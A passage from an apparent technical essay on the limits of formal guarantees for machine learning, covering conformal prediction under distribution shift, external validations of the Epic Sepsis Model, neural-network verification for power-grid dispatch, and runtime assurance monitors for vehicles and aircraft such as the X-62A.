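The kidney study proposes using a fall in coverage as an alarm for distribution shift. This is sensible, but the hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows the patients' true diagnoses, so the alarm may come late. Tests that look for any change in the data are a poor substitute. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used business records from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Two standard tests detected a shift in every prediction task but could not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed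 from those where it held.

### Repairs and what they assume

If the mix of patients changes, developers can give some calibration patients more weight. Suppose people over 70 make up 10% of the calibration sample and 30% of a hospital's new patients. Each older patient's score then counts three times, and each younger patient's score counts about 0.78 times. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of patients changes but outcomes for a given kind of patient do not. The weights must be correct, and the calibration sample must include every kind of patient the hospital will see, because a missing group has no scores to reweight. The threshold also becomes less precise when a few patients are heavily weighted.

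Group-wise calibration computes a separate threshold for each group, such as men and women or patients with and without a particular blood test. Coverage then holds in every group, even if the proportions of the groups change, as long as old and new patients are exchangeable within each group. This solves the problem in the 78% example if the groups are the right ones. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* cites research on skin images in which group-wise calibration maintained coverage across demographic groups.

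The method does not help when patients change within a group. In the intensive-care study, it brought coverage closer to 90% in whichever of two groups was further from it, for all three models on both databases, but by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. For one model tested on different care units of a single hospital, the average deviation fell from 8.3 points to 5.2. The method also needs enough patients in each group. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration patients gets a set containing every outcome, and at 99% coverage the minimum rises to 99 patients. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a hospital cannot calibrate separately for every combination.

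Online adjustment changes the threshold as outcomes arrive. The program might start with an accepted miss rate of 10%, lower it by 0.9 percentage points after each miss and raise it by 0.1 points after each success. The adjustments cancel out at nine successes per miss, so coverage approaches 90% in the long run even if the patients are not exchangeable. But the hospital must learn each outcome soon enough to use it, and the guarantee is only an average over time. The program could miss many patients during an outbreak and make up for it later with sets that are too large. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* found that online adjustment restored average coverage after a severe shift but made the sets substantially less informative.

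*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends a simpler remedy, which is to collect a new calibration sample at each site. This replaces the assumption that hospitals resemble each other with the assumption that a hospital's future patients will resemble its recent ones. The second assumption is usually easier to defend, but it still has to be checked, and collecting enough cases of a rare disease takes time.

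### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the electronic record software of Epic Systems, a US company. Its first version, released in 2018, calculated a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Hospitals had no formal guarantee for it, only the developer's performance figures, so the case shows how far reported performance can fail to transfer but is not an example of a theorem failing.

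Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred (67%). About one in eight of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis.

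Much of the gap came from different definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores that came after clinicians had already acted. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore reflects a poor choice of specification as well as any distribution shift between patient groups.

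Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company argued the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Jercich also notes that the threshold used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more septic patients. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC of 0.63, which covers all thresholds.

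Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time and whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Finding them could have been valuable, but it would have taken about 38 alerts to find each one.

Later studies suggested that the model partly detected doctors' own suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives its accuracy as 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. A culture order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well, but a warning based on it gives the doctor little new information. Performance also differed between hospitals, and Michigan Medicine's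 *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters, that set out to explain why.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Three independent evaluations appeared in 2026: Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*; Dutta, McMurry and colleagues' *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*; and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

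| Evaluation | Version and setting | Encounters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First version, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, tuned locally, same patients | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, trained locally, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
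| Tuttle and colleagues | Second version, not adapted, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction |

The second version outperformed the first on the same patients at all four health systems, and this time outside tests supported the developer's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools performed worse than the company had reported, and TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the pooled AUC for the sepsis model as 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, which is a fair objection to using that figure to judge the current model.

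The score still means different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of septic patients, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. The 60% excludes patients who became septic in their first hour, without a blood count, because Epic advises against using their scores. They made up 30% of Michigan's septic patients. Counting them as missed reduces the share caught there to about 42%, although no system could have warned doctors about them much earlier.

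A change in the mix of patients can change a model's AUC even if its performance on each kind of patient stays the same. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. Many of these patients are easy to tell apart from septic ones. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. A hospital with fewer minor emergencies could therefore report a lower AUC for the same model. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but their study period lasted less than six months.

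The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle and colleagues first took the highest score for each patient, limited to the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis, and found about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, as a doctor would receive them, they found about 24 for every true one. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about 1% of those under 34 and 32% of those over 69.

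Epic's separate sepsis model for children shows that progress on one population does not carry over to another. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency encounters in New York, in which the model identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases. It identified only 22% of cases among Black children, but this estimate must be imprecise because there were so few cases in total.

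### What a guarantee would have changed

A conformal guarantee of 90% average coverage would have been of little use for the first Epic model. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the Michigan hospitalisations, so predicting "no sepsis" every time would have met the guarantee while missing every case.

A guarantee that covered 90% of septic patients would have been more revealing. If the scores of septic and other patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.63 means that a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the septic patients also flags about 79% of the others. The bell-curve assumption fits the Michigan data reasonably well. Under it, the threshold of 6 should catch about 32% of septic patients, and it actually caught 33%. The hospital would have seen from the number of alerts how weak the model was before anyone relied on it, although calibration would not have improved the model itself.

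The benefit depends on calibrating with the right patients and the right definition of the outcome. If Epic had calibrated on billing codes, the guarantee would have applied only to those codes. Coverage also doesn't measure timing unless the specification includes it, so an alert an hour after the first dose of antibiotics could count as a success.

Using the model can break exchangeability. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use these orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this could have made the second version look more accurate. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after its introduction, which makes a large effect less likely but does not rule one out.

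### Certifying a failure rate over a declared domain

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) goes further than coverage and proposes a two-stage process for certifying that a system's failure rate is low enough for use. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of input variations, ε, over which that limit must hold. The developer then estimates the system's failure probability by sampling, and the system passes only if an upper bound on that probability is at most δ.

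The sampling tool, RoMA, takes one input and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tool calculates how often the confidence would cross a failure threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the model's weights, so an outside body could check a commercial product.

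On the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex had analysed, RoMA's estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations. That is accurate enough for some purposes, but not for the emergency braking system Levy and Perl use to illustrate their proposal. Its target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than that. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2t²) samples for a margin of t at 99% confidence, which is about 23,000 for t = 0.01 and about 2.3 billion billion for t = 10⁻⁹. The braking example includes no test images, measured failures or certified bound, so it doesn't show that any system can pass.

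For a hospital, a target of a few percent would be more realistic, and the main difficulty is the changing mix of patients. Suppose an authority allows a failure rate of 4%. A sepsis model fails for 2% of patients who arrive with an infection and 12% of those who develop one on a ward. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of patients, the overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

and the model passes. The hospital then opens a transplant unit, and the second group grows to 40%. The rate becomes

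0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%

The model has not changed, and every new patient belongs to a group that the certificate covered. A monitor that checks whether each patient is in the declared domain would raise no alarm.

Levy and Perl accept that a material change in the environment invalidates the certificate, and they require a new one when the domain changes. Their framework offers a partial remedy because it adds up the failure rates of separate conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A hospital that knew the rate for each group could update the weights every month and see the total rise above 4%. An authority could instead require every group to meet the limit separately, so that the mix of groups no longer mattered. This model would fail that stricter test from the start. Neither approach would catch a change within a group, such as a new type of infection.

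Another limitation is that gRoMA applies RoMA only to inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so the result describes how stable the correct answers are under small changes. The calculation would exclude the 1,709 septic patients whom the first Epic model missed. A hospital would need to estimate ordinary errors separately, which it can do by comparing the model's predictions with patients' recorded outcomes.

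Even this direct approach takes time. The 2026 evaluation recorded 1,345 sepsis cases at Michigan in four months. That is enough to estimate the share of missed cases to within about four percentage points at 99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality. Narrowing the margin to one point would take nearly six years at the same rate. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative, and a sharper calculation would cut this to a little over three years if the model misses about 40% of cases. The hospital would still have to assume that its patients, treatments and recording practices stayed much the same throughout.

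## From a verified component to a safe power grid

Grid operators can express much of the harm they want to avoid as numbers, because every generator and transmission line has a rated limit. Power grids are therefore a good test of the fourth premise, that a component's guarantee carries over to the whole system. A neural network can provably satisfy every limit in its own equations while a line in the grid it controls is overloaded.

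### Choosing generator outputs

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, within the limits of all generators and lines. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but its line to the town can carry only 100 MW. A local plant charges $50. The cheapest permitted choice is 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, at $4,500 an hour. This solution uses the line's full capacity, so a program that approximates it with 103 MW from the distant plant would overload the line.

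Operators have to solve this problem repeatedly as demand, wind and sunshine change. The full version for alternating current, AC-OPF, is non-convex, so a solver can get stuck on an answer that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Engineers often use a linear approximation called DC-OPF, which, despite its name, still models an alternating-current grid but treats voltage magnitudes as constant.

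Even the simpler version takes time to solve when an operator wants to study thousands of scenarios. Researchers therefore train neural networks on solved examples to predict generator outputs directly from the demand at each location. Early networks for DC-OPF were about 100 times faster than a conventional solver.

### The worst violation over all permitted demands

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated how badly such networks could break the limits. They let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. If D is the set of all such demands, g(d) is the network's choice of generator outputs for demand d, and F is the resulting flow on a line, the worst overload of that line is

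max over d in D of ( |F(g(d), d)| − limit ), or zero if this is negative

In the DC model, F is a weighted sum of what each location produces and consumes. The networks use ReLU neurons, so the researchers could describe each neuron with linear equations and an on/off variable. They gave these equations to an optimisation program, which searched for the demand that maximised the violation. When it finishes, the program returns both the worst violation and the demand that causes it. This took about five minutes on a laptop for each network of 150 neurons.

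For comparison, they took the worst violation among the 100,000 demands they had sampled to train and test the networks. The table gives results for five of their seven benchmark grids, each averaged over five networks. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads connect.

| Grid | Generator limit: worst sampled (MW) | Generator limit: worst calculated (MW) | Line limit: worst sampled (MW) | Line limit: worst calculated (MW) |
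|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across all seven grids, the calculated worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst sampled one, and up to 32.7 times for line limits on the 118-bus grid. Average performance was even less informative about the worst case. The largest line overload on the 118-bus grid averaged only 1.35 MW over the test cases. For the 57-bus grid, the calculation showed that no permitted demand would overload a line.

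These figures may not be exact because, to save time, the researchers fixed about 56% of the neurons as always on or always off after those neurons stayed in the same state across all 100,000 samples. A demand outside the samples might switch one of them, and the optimisation would then exclude that demand. Unless separate bounds prove that these neurons cannot switch, the true worst case could be higher than the figure in the table. The large gap between sampled and calculated violations would remain, because the optimiser found actual demands that cause the larger violations.

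The worst cases occurred at the edges of the permitted load range. On three grids, narrowing each load's range to 68–92% of its maximum cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. Venzke and colleagues therefore suggest training a neural network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in service. A network that has to work at full load would then need training on demands above 100% of the maximum, where they found that DC-OPF often has no solution.

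### Larger grids and full AC models

By 2025 researchers could calculate worst-case bounds for AC-OPF. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included the bounds in training, so that the network learned to reduce its worst possible violation as well as its average error. They used benchmark grids of 57 to 793 buses and compared two designs:

- A "power" network predicts the power and voltage settings of the generators. A conventional power-flow solver then calculates the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. This was 40 to 140 times faster than solving AC-OPF.
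- A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas give the flows directly. This was about 6,800 to 60,000 times faster.

On the 793-bus grid, training the voltage network with worst-case bounds reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. After the same training on the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line.

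The largest voltage violation among 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid was 0.05 times nominal. The true worst case could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.35, because the verifier was limited to 300 seconds and its bounds may be loose. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 0.35 may be too high for widespread use. They are less concerned about generator settings, which an operator can cap. But other generators then have to make up the shortfall, which changes the flows on the lines.

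In *Loop-OPF*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) applied a neural network to grids of up to 9,241 buses. Each layer performs one step of a conventional optimisation method, and training adjusts only the step sizes. If the steps converge, the answer is provably optimal and within all the limits of the DC model. In practice the program stops after at most 600 steps, so small violations can remain. On a 1,354-bus grid, the worst line overload in each test case averaged 1.6% of the line's rating.

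### How a proved limit can still overload a line

Suppose a verifier proves, using the DC model, that a certain line never carries more than 98 MW. The line could still exceed its rating of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), because the rating covers both active and reactive power. Active power, measured in megawatts, does useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. It does no net work but still uses the line's capacity.

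Engineers combine the two into apparent power, which is the quantity that Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, use for line limits. If the line carries 98 MW and 30 MVAr, its apparent power is

√(98² + 30²) ≈ 102.5 MVA

The line is overloaded even though the proof is correct, because the DC model leaves out reactive power. At 98 MW, the line has room for only about 19.9 MVAr of reactive power. An engineer who knew that reactive power never exceeded 30 MVAr could prove a stricter limit of 95.4 MW. But the DC model cannot establish the 30 MVAr bound, and it also ignores losses, so its active-power figure is approximate.

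Using an AC model removes this error, but Giraud and colleagues found that a grid can still exceed its limits when one of its components has been verified. On the 118-bus grid, they proved that their power network always keeps the generators' voltage settings within limits. In tests, some lines still exceeded their limits by up to 0.13 per unit, a measure relative to a standard reference value. The verifier could not check the lines because the external solver computes their flows by repeated approximation, which leaves no fixed formula to analyse. On the 300-bus grid, training with worst-case bounds nearly halved the proved bound on generator power violations, but the worst line overload in tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77 per unit.

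The voltage network avoids the external solver, but its predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that may differ from the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, the total active demand matched to within about 1.3%, but the average mismatch at individual buses was about 15%. The real grid will therefore settle at voltages different from the predicted ones that the proof covers.

### Outages, bad measurements and other controllers

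Grids also change while they are running. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60 MW and have a limit of 100 MW. If one fails, the other must carry 120 MW. Operators therefore plan for the loss of any single major element, a rule called N-1. The guarantees from Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout, so they no longer apply once a line fails.

One way to cover outages is to include them in the property. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes how to verify line flows after the loss of one element, again using the DC model. The number of cases grows quickly if several elements can fail together. The 300-bus benchmark has 411 lines and transformers, so there are 411 possible single outages and 84,255 possible pairs.

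Chehade and Zhu instead give their network the current layout as an input, so its guarantee applies to a new layout without retraining. They also tested whether a single set of generator outputs would keep the 300-bus grid within its limits before and after any of 32 line outages. Their method succeeded in all 2,000 test cases, compared with 1.4% and 15.7% for two other learned methods. None of the 32 outages split the grid into separate parts, and these tests also used the DC model. If the control room wrongly recorded a switch as closed, the method would receive the wrong layout and solve the problem for a different grid.

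Measurements can be wrong too. Suppose a load with a maximum of 80 MW is drawing all 80, but its meter reads 50. Both values are within the 60–100% range, so a range check misses the error. The network schedules 30 MW too little generation, and the slack generator, which makes up any difference between supply and demand, provides the rest. If half of the extra power travels along a line already carrying 98 MW, the line will carry 113 MW. Lines near the slack generator were already a weak point in the networks that Venzke and colleagues studied. In 24 of 35 cases, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to that generator's bus.

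Verifiers can allow for some measurement error. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) considers noise in voltages, power injections and the electrical properties of lines. Earlier work on graph neural networks, whose structure follows the grid's, mostly allowed for noise at the buses or changes in the connections. A failed meter or an attacker may still produce readings with larger errors than such a proof allows.

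Controllers that each work correctly alone can still interact badly. Suppose a learned controller and a battery controller both detect a 50 MW shortage, and each adds 50 MW. The grid now has a 50 MW surplus, so each cuts its output by 50 MW and the shortage returns. Either controller alone would have fixed the shortage in one step. A proof about a single dispatch decision cannot rule out this cycle, for the same reason that the single-moment proofs about ACAS Xu could not rule out collisions.

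### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a formal method for combining proofs about separate parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part comes with a conditional promise: if its assumptions hold, its guarantee holds. Engineers can connect two parts if the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second:

(A₁ ⇒ G₁), (G₁ ⇒ A₂) and (A₂ ⇒ G₂) together give A₁ ⇒ G₂

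The table applies this to the overloaded line, using invented figures. A state estimator is a program that estimates the grid's condition by combining meter readings.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator | At most two meters are faulty, and the recorded switch positions are correct | Each load estimate is within 1 MW of the truth |
| Learned dispatch | Each load estimate is within 1 MW, and voltages are in their normal range | The line carries at most 95 MW |
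| Voltage control | The line carries at most 95 MW | Voltages stay in their normal range, and the line carries at most 30 MVAr |
| Line | It carries at most 95 MW and 30 MVAr | Apparent power is at most 99.6 MVA |

Every guarantee has to be at least as strong as the assumption it supports. If the estimator were guaranteed to be accurate only to within 5 MW, the chain of guarantees would fail at the second row, even though each proof would still be correct.

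The reasoning in this example is also circular, because learned dispatch relies on normal voltages and voltage control relies on a limited flow, so neither guarantee has independent support. Engineers can avoid this by showing that both conditions hold at the start, and that if both hold at one moment, each part preserves its own condition until the next. This requires a model of how quickly the parts respond. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work the limits on how fast generators can change their output.

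Several links in such a chain are still missing. The proofs from Venzke and colleagues and from Giraud and colleagues take the demand figures as exact, so they don't need a guarantee from the state estimator, but they also don't cover its errors. The DC proofs don't bound reactive power. For the AC power network, the chain breaks at the external solver, because its results don't yet have guaranteed bounds. Giraud and colleagues propose calculating these bounds as a next step.

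Chevalier and colleagues tried to analyse a longer chain. Their network decides which power lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfires, a problem that a conventional solver cannot finish in 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The control room then adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The researchers searched for the conditions in which the network's decisions would cut off the most demand despite the control room's best response. Their search always found larger losses than random sampling did.

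However, their result is only a lower bound on the worst case, so the method can reveal that a network is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe. For example, it might show that the network could cut off at least 200 MW, but it could not rule out 300 MW. The true figure could be higher because they simplified the physics in a way that makes the control room's task easier, and because their search may miss the worst input.

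### What grid operators use today

Grid operators mostly describe less direct uses of machine learning. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, discusses forecasting and tools that give control-room staff real-time information and recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). PJM (2024), which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, wrote that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

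None of the research or operators' accounts discussed here describes a formally verified learned controller running a live grid in closed loop, where its decisions take effect without human approval. The worst-case results come from benchmark models, so there is no operating record to show whether grids with verified networks have fewer failures.

Some modern local controllers in industrial equipment already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies in the US and abroad. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general, so this example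 does not establish that such models control power grids.

The agencies recommend that operators:

- understand the risks of AI and train their staff;
- check that there is a good case for using AI in each application, and manage the security of its data and the role of suppliers;
- set up governance and test models continuously;
- keep oversight and failsafes in place, and include AI in their incident response plans.

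Several of the risks CISA lists would break the assumptions behind a proof. Poor sensor data makes the input bounds unreliable, and changes to the physical process can make a model less accurate over time. The recommendation to keep testing is useful even for a verified network, because the proof may not cover the grid after it changes.

An operator may also need less from the proof than the research suggests. Before acting on a network's recommendation, the control room can run a conventional power-flow calculation for current conditions and reject any dispatch that overloads a line. The time measured for the power network in the tests by Giraud and colleagues already included such a calculation, so the control room would still save much of that time with this check. The check covers only current conditions, which is enough for that decision, but the control room needs another dispatch ready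 in case the first one fails. The check also relies on the same meter readings and switch records as the network, so an error in those could make both wrong.

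## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A control room that checks a neural network's recommendation before acting on it is using a simple form of runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a component that nobody has proved safe and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup when necessary. The safety proof then covers the monitor and the backup and need not cover the network, which avoids the difficulty of verifying large networks. However, the proof now depends on what the monitor can detect.

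### How the Simplex arrangement works

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known version, called Simplex. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace later designs for aircraft and cars back to it. It has four parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, does the job in normal conditions. Nobody has verified it.
- A backup controller does much less, but engineers can verify it. In a car, it might only brake.
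- A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still recover if the high-performance controller stayed in charge until the next check.
- A switching rule hands control to the backup as soon as the answer is no.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and must stay two metres from any obstacle. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so braking must start at least 12 metres away. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can cover three more metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller at 15 metres.

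The Simplex theorem states that the car will keep its distance, whatever the network does, under three premises:

1. The monitor sees the true state of the car and its surroundings.
2. The switch takes effect in time.
3. The backup is safe from every state at which the monitor may call it.

The proof starts with the car in a state from which the backup can recover. At each check, the network keeps control only if the backup will still be able to recover at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still recover. The car therefore never reaches a state from which the backup cannot recover. The proof does not depend on the network's size or training.

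The guarantee depends heavily on its premises. If the sensor overstates the distance by three metres, the car may start braking only nine metres from the obstacle and hit it. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle even though the sensor and the switch both worked.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup might return it to level flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that repeatedly simulates this recovery from the aircraft's current state. Let h be the aircraft's distance from a limit, such as a minimum altitude. Let h_b measure how far the aircraft is inside a set of states that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The safety margin is

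min(smallest h during the recovery, h_b at the end of the recovery)

If an aircraft is 400 metres above its minimum altitude and the recovery would lose 300 metres, the margin is 100 metres, as long as the recovery ends well inside the safe set. The theorem guarantees that the backup can keep the margin from falling below zero, but only if the model of the aircraft's motion is correct.

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, contrast this with filtering, which changes a command only as much as safety requires. Singletary and colleagues' Guardrails system blends the pilot's command with the backup controller's, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks.

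### The aircraft-taxiing case

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme supported research on the safety of vehicles that contain learned components. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, one team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built a runtime assurance system for Boeing's experimental taxiing platform.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steered by a neural network's estimate, from camera images, of the position of the runway or taxiway centreline. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on a runway. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline without using the network, and a fourth assessed the network's input.

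| Monitor | What it did | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Added up GPS velocity over time | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Found the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS was unavailable or less accurate; also to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Added up measured acceleration over time | When GPS and computer vision were both unavailable |
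| Confidence | Checked whether the image resembled the training data | To help the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

Errors accumulate when a monitor adds up measurements to estimate position. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second produces a position error of six metres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces one of 18 metres. This is why the GPS estimate needed correcting and the inertial one was a last resort.

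A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program then predicted where the aircraft would stop and ordered it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also shortened the stopping distance, which falls to a quarter when speed halves. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs met those specifications.

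The team deliberately trained networks badly so that they would fail. They trained one only on morning images and had it guide the aircraft at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it guide the aircraft at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and maintained safety in both cases, but doesn't give the number of runs or the rates of missed failures and false alarms. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, a 2020 conference paper on the project, also presents the work as a demonstration.

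Unfamiliar light was also a fairly easy test, because it does not affect GPS. A harder test would have degraded the GPS signal at the same time, so that the computer-vision monitor had to find the centreline in the same difficult light as the network.

Cofer asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because GPS provides another way to measure position. A network that recognises pedestrians is harder to check, because the monitor also has to recognise them. Developers can also try to improve the network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a separate project in which researchers searched runway scenarios for failures of Boeing's system and retrained its network.

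### What guards the learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight controls. DARPA reports that EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew different AI algorithms on it, with a safety pilot on board.

The X-62A's main automatic safeguard is a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting", because things still look bad at first, but said that the trips protect the aircraft very well. Hobbs and colleagues add that experiments must stay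 within a reduced range of flight conditions, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots could also disconnect the AI but never had to during its dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat during a later test. The 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. This is encouraging, but automatic systems may still have intervened on flights where the pilots did not.

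An aircraft's instruments can measure its speed, altitude and acceleration fairly directly, so a monitor that checks limits on them has good data on the aircraft's true state. Avoiding another aircraft also requires knowing where that aircraft is. Hobbs and colleagues describe Have Raider, an earlier formation-flying project on the same jet, in which the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted and the safety pilot remained the main protection.

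Singletary and colleagues have since tested Guardrails on the X-62A, in 14 scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. If the 14 scenarios were independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that Guardrails fails in fewer than about 19% of such cases. In these tests, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related filter with a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

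Flight tests have therefore covered learned controllers and a filter with a formal guarantee separately. The learned controllers flew under conventional safety trips, and the filter flew with a human pilot. In a NASA flight campaign that did not use the X-62A, onboard safety software directed the aircraft in response to hazards (Ancel, 2024).

### Shared causes of failure

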